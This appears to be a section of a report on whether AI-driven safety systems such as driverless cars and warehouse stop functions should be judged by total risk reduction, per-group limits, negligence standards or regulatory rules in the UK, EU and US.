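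A correction can reach every car just as fast, but so can an update that doesn't work. Waymo owns its fleet, so it has no owners to notify, and the June update took two weeks. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus switched off its flashing lights or withdrew its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

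A few days without an entry after an update are poor evidence that the update worked. There were eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four and a half days. At that rate, there would be about an even chance of three days without an entry even if the update had changed nothing. It would have taken two weeks without an entry to show with 95% confidence that entries had become any rarer, assuming the same amount of freeway driving, and longer if entries come in clusters.

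Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to part of the fleet first. At Waymo's mileage in the first half of 2026, an update that added one injury per million miles would cause about 17 extra injuries a month if the whole fleet had it, but fewer than two if only a tenth of the cars did. However, a good correction also reaches most of the fleet late. Keeping cars off the roads where the fault occurs avoids this problem, because the restriction can apply to every car at once while a few cars test the new software. Passengers then have to travel some other way, which also has risks.

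### How much weight one case can bear

Vivid accidents, such as a woman being trapped under a driverless car, can distort judgement because people remember them but cannot picture the injuries that better driving has prevented. A regulator who reacted only to memorable accidents could easily ban a system that lowers total risk.

The statistics support this objection with respect to frequency. Suppose a new kind of accident has happened once in 5 million miles of driving. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from one in about 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million, a range of more than two hundredfold. Even that interval understates the uncertainty if the rate was calculated only because the accident happened, because with thousands of possible kinds of accident, some very rare ones will have happened by now.

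A risk calculation includes only the hazards that someone has listed, so it treats the risk from any other hazard as zero. In the forklift safety case, the branch on induced harm covered only injuries from false stops. Suppose the truck also backs up to clear the aisle after bumping into something, and one day it backs over a worker who has fallen behind it. Testing for false stops would not have revealed this hazard. A single report is enough to add it to the list, and the maker can then measure how often the truck fails to detect a dummy lying on the floor.

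With the cautious limits used earlier, the total was 5.12 injuries per million hours, against a baseline of 8. Backing over people would have to cause nearly 3 more injuries per million hours to overturn the claim that total risk falls. One accident would not refute that claim, but the maker should fix the fault long before injuries reach that rate.

A single accident can refute an absolute claim, such as that a truck never moves while somebody is under it. It can also show that a safeguard is not independent of the failure it is supposed to catch. Uber's test driver was there to catch the software's mistakes, but the software required her attention so little that she stopped watching.

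A single accident is a poor guide to the remedy, because investigators examine the accident that happened and not the ones that the same behaviour prevented. After the Cruise crash, an obvious rule would be to forbid driverless cars from moving after a collision. Suppose somebody is under the car in one collision out of 1,000. For every 1,000 collisions, the rule prevents one person from being dragged but leaves 999 other cars where they stopped. If two of those cars are hit with equally serious results, the rule does more harm than good. A sensor that detects a person under the car would avoid this trade-off, provided its false alarms don't leave too many cars standing in traffic.

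## Whether a lower total risk is enough

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because they kept doing something dangerous, although nobody had shown that they injured more people there than human drivers do. Anyone who thinks total harm should decide such cases has reason to object, since Waymo's injury rate elsewhere is far below the human one. Others hold that a low total doesn't excuse every dangerous behavior that contributes to it. More data won't settle this dispute, because it is partly about values.

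### What a refusal costs

The first argument for judging a safety function by total risk is that rejecting it can leave more people injured. In the busy warehouse, trucks injure 10 people per million hours without the stop function and 3 with it, and false stops cause one of those 3 injuries. A manager who rejects the function to avoid that one injury allows 8 others.

Delaying deployment does as much harm as refusing it, for as long as the delay lasts. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did a twentieth of the driving, each year of delay would lead to about 200 more deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, *The Enemy of Good*, with popularising the view that being 10% safer should be enough to deploy.

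This argument covers only systems that are already safer than what they replace. A bolder version accepts extra deaths now if early deployment brings much safer cars sooner. Suppose 300 extra deaths could bring forward by one year a technology that saves 1,000 lives a year. Early deployment would then save lives on average only if the chance of success is above 30%, and developers have a motive to overestimate that chance. Koopman and Widen also object on ethical grounds that today's road users would bear the extra risk for the benefit of future ones.

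### When one group's risk rises

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, agree that a system should have to lower total harm, but deny that this is enough. Koopman imagines American road deaths falling from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that has run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this, but uses it to show that few people would call such an outcome a success. In a less extreme case, nobody inside a car dies, but pedestrian deaths triple from the 7,522 recorded in 2022. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

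In an invented town, engineers can choose between two designs for a driverless car. Design A protects its passengers well but often fails to anticipate children. Design B slows down wherever a child might appear, so it gets hit from behind more often.

| Injuries per year (invented) | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 800 | 300 | 380 |
| Adult pedestrians | 160 | 140 | 140 |
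| Child pedestrians | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 560 |

Design A has the lowest total risk, with a risk ratio of 0.52, but it doubles injuries to children. Design B leaves no group worse off than before, but results in 80 more injured occupants and 40 fewer injured children than A. Someone who considers a child's injury more than twice as bad as an occupant's would prefer B even on a weighted total.

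Koopman rejects weights of this kind because, with any single number, the concerns of one group can override those of another. Koopman instead proposes a set of limits, all of which a system must meet. One would require lower total harm, and another would rule out a substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. Once a system meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

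Limits still involve trade-offs, even though they don't make them explicit. If protecting those 40 children took 400 extra occupant injuries instead of 80, the limit would still rule out design A, but many people would hesitate to apply it. Holding each group to its present risk also treats the present distribution of risk as fair, although pedestrians already bear a risk that drivers impose on them. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen summarise, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk and that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities.

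A limit for each group is also much harder to check than a limit on the total. Even with 50 million miles of data, Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. The groups that Koopman and Widen want to protect include road workers, children, people with sensory impairments and people with darker skin, and there will be even less data on most of them. If a regulator tests 20 groups whose risk hasn't changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag one of them on average. The regulator would have to choose the groups in advance, and probably rely on staged tests for the smallest ones.

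### Negligence and known defects

If a human driver ran a red light and killed somebody on a crossing, a court wouldn't ask how many accidents the driver had avoided in the previous 40 years. Koopman and Widen want courts to hold the computer in a driverless car to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. They expect the public to reject driverless cars that kill people through gross traffic violations, even if the cars halve the number of deaths.

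Liability for a crash doesn't settle whether self-driving cars should stay on the road. A human driver who causes one negligent crash usually pays through insurance and keeps driving. Koopman therefore proposes that the cars should not behave in any way that could lose a human driver their licence. This limit is hard to apply to a fleet in which every car uses the same driving software. Waymo's cars covered nearly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, about as far as 1,400 people drive in a year, so a penalty-point system made for individuals would ban almost any fleet. Koopman recognises the difficulty but thinks reckless driving still shouldn't be ignored. It would be fairer to compare the fleet's serious violations per million miles with the rate for human drivers, but hardly anyone has measured the human rate.

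The dispute over known defects is narrower than it seems, because even people who care only about total risk should demand a repair that lowers it. A risk ratio compares having a system with not having it, but once a repair exists, the system can also be compared with its repaired version. The repaired version has the lower total risk if the repair works and causes little new harm. European regulators made the corrected successor to TCAS version 7.0 mandatory, even though version 7.0 lowered collision risk.

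People still disagree about whether the system may run until the repair is ready. In the invented town, design A prevents 480 injuries a year overall. If a software repair for the danger to children takes three months, withdrawing the cars until then would result in 120 more injuries overall, while leaving them on the road would injure 10 more children than human drivers would. Keeping the cars away from streets near schools for those months could prevent most of those 10 injuries and preserve most of the benefit. California's ban was similarly limited, applying only to freeways.

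### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car safety standards rely on a different idea from positive risk balance. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that American law also requires vehicles on public roads to be free of unreasonable risk.

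The definition doesn't specify who judges the risk. A 2019 industry white paper calls a risk acceptable if the developer accepts it and it meets legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises this wording for seeming to give developers too much say.

A system can pass either test and fail the other. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. No engineer could point to a defect, so in practice nobody would find an unreasonable risk, yet there would be more crashes than today. Conversely, a fleet with few crashes may repeatedly drive past stopped school buses, and a regulator can find that behavior unreasonable before any child gets hurt.

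Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, treat the comparison with human drivers as one part of the evidence for absence of unreasonable risk. In a later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues argue that developers need to consider both total crash rates and the car's behaviour in single events, and that choosing between them is a false choice. They also give the practical reason that nobody can yet combine the risks from every source in such a complex system into one number. Before release, a developer can therefore estimate only part of the total, and has to confirm the estimate once the cars are in service.

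Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a system is ready. Waymo's own reviews use twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines before a release |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with causes above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether requirements have passed their checks, and the risk from any that haven't |
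| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
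| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining gaps in behaviour, with deadlines for closing the serious ones |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service |

Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to a positive risk balance. The collision avoidance tests use an internal model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict as the reference, a stricter standard than the average driver. Other criteria cover the kinds of harm that worry Koopman, including traffic violations, danger to pedestrians and cars that block the road.

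Waymo's criteria differ from Koopman's limits mainly in that no criterion takes priority over the others, whereas failing any one of Koopman's limits means rejection. The staff responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which weighs the results together and makes a recommendation. A company safety board then decides. A single event can still stop a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

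The paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell whether a predicted rise in cyclist injuries would block a release or merely count against it. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use.

Waymo's board also decides the terms of a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap total mileage, and allow more of that mileage in cities the company knows well. A limited release delivers some of the benefit, which weakens the argument that caution means leaving all of the baseline harm in place.

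### Safer than whom

The average driver is an easy standard to beat because a minority of drivers cause much of the harm. Suppose 10% of miles are driven by people who are drunk, distracted or reckless, and these miles produce 40% of the injuries. The other drivers then have two thirds of the average injury rate. An automated car that is 25% safer than average would be about 12% more dangerous than the other drivers.

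Total injuries would therefore depend on who switches. Injuries would fall by a quarter on the miles the car took over if it attracted all kinds of drivers equally, but would rise if only careful people bought it. Comparing the car with the average driver gives the right answer about total harm only in the first case, and careful drivers can't use that comparison to decide whether to switch.

Britain has debated the choice in the most detail. Its Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles*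 (2026), the government proposes the first standard. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above this one, and that a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

That standard is hard to measure too. The Department deals with this by describing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and controlling the vehicle smoothly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

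Some people want more than a lower total risk. Several respondents to a British call for evidence argued that the public expects driverless cars to be as safe as trains and aircraft. The Department for Transport summarised the 80 responses in June 2026. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly accepted only a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human baseline, which makes its cars five to six times as safe on this measure. That would reach the tolerable level but not the broadly acceptable one.

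A comparison with drivers can also give the AI credit for other equipment. Suppose an automated car has 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same model would have even fewer deaths if people drove it themselves with the braking on. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of a driver-supervised automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment. The cars still did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

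The strictest comparator for a protective device in a factory is often the best conventional device on the market. If a laser scanner leaves 2 injuries per million hours and the AI camera leaves 3, a company that chooses the camera accepts one avoidable injury per million hours, however many there were before. But if the laser is so expensive that most warehouses would fit nothing, insisting on it leaves those warehouses with 10 injuries per million hours. The right baseline for estimating the AI's effect is what would really be in use without it. Whether the company should have bought the laser is a separate question about what is reasonable to ask of the company, which ALARP addresses directly.

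### Do AI's promised benefits weaken older limits?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West object to how people in the AI industry weigh benefits against risks. They write mainly about armed forces using large general-purpose models, but they warn that military practice also sets precedents for civilian safety.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society has made no such decision about AI, so developers have set their own limits, and that they justify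 lax ones by citing the need to win an arms race with China or benefits that nobody has demonstrated.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit. They argue that AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people, so the rules for safety-critical machines should apply even when a machine does a person's job. Functional safety expresses those rules as safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protection may fail on between 1% and 10% of demands, and at level 2, on between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose a hazard requires level 2, and the human lookout who now guards against it misses 5% of demands. An AI that misses 4% does better than the lookout but still falls well short of level 2.

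The best reply is that rejecting this AI keeps the lookout, who is worse. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves note that researchers in Starr's field didn't compare machines with human error, because people couldn't substitute for the systems they studied. Where people already do the work, an absolute limit can block a safer replacement. American road traffic kills almost 120 people a year per million inhabitants, so human driving would fail Starr's limit for nuclear power, as would a car that was 10% safer.

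This reply depends on a measured benefit, but many of the benefits that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise are only promised. It also fails if a conventional device could meet level 2 at a reasonable cost, or if the AI would replace protection that already meets that level. And it doesn't answer their point about who decides, because showing that its system causes less harm than people do doesn't give a company the authority to decide how much harm the public should accept.

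### What the rules require

Most legal rules give less weight to total harm than the public debate does. None of those below treats a lower total as sufficient.

| Rule | Is lower total harm required? | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | Royal Assent in May 2024; safety principles due before Parliament in 2027 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Indirectly, through the careful-driver standard | Expected in force in early 2027, if adopted |
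| US vehicle safety law | No | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for safety components in products | No | 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text; in 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028 |

The British Act comes closest to adopting positive risk balance. The government must write its safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim covers harm to everyone on the road, including people who never use an automated car. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself safely and legally, so lowering total risk can't make up for routinely breaking traffic law.

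The UK government drafted ten safety principles for automated vehicles, and its consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). It plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027 (Department for Transport, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). A separate permit scheme covers driverless passenger services. The government laid the regulations for that scheme before Parliament on 23 April 2026 (UK Parliament, *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme*, 2026).

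The draft approach assumes that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, the roads will be safer overall. This is plausible but not guaranteed. A car that drives carefully may still surprise the drivers behind it, or share a rare fault with its whole fleet. As a check, the Act requires the government to assess the performance of the whole fleet each year.

According to the Department for Transport, the new UN regulation would require automated vehicles to be no less safe than a competent and careful driver. It would also require a safety case, a safety management system and in-service monitoring to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Two existing rules, UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, already combine absence of unreasonable risk with a human baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025)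 finds that only the EU rule ties the criteria to the system's operating domain. Without that link, a developer could compare a car that drives only on dry motorways with people who drive on all roads in all weather.

American regulators don't approve cars before sale, and they enforce the absence of unreasonable risk mostly through recalls. A recall concerns a specific defect. Koopman points out that a model with an unusually high crash rate but no identifiable cause would probably not trigger one. A good overall record doesn't protect a company from recalls either, as Waymo's four in 2026 show.

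The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove or reduce risks by design as far as possible, guard against those that remain, and warn users about any that are left. An independent body must assess the conformity of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These requirements cover the hazards of the machine and don't include showing that accidents fall overall.

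The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. The Commission's first draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser, in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), called this unworkable if read narrowly, and favoured a test of reasonableness that avoids obvious disproportion between a risk and the effort spent on it. The adopted text requires reduction "as far as technically feasible", which, read literally, still leaves little room to consider cost or the harm that delay causes. Showing that injuries had fallen from 10 to 3 would not be enough if a better design could feasibly prevent one more.
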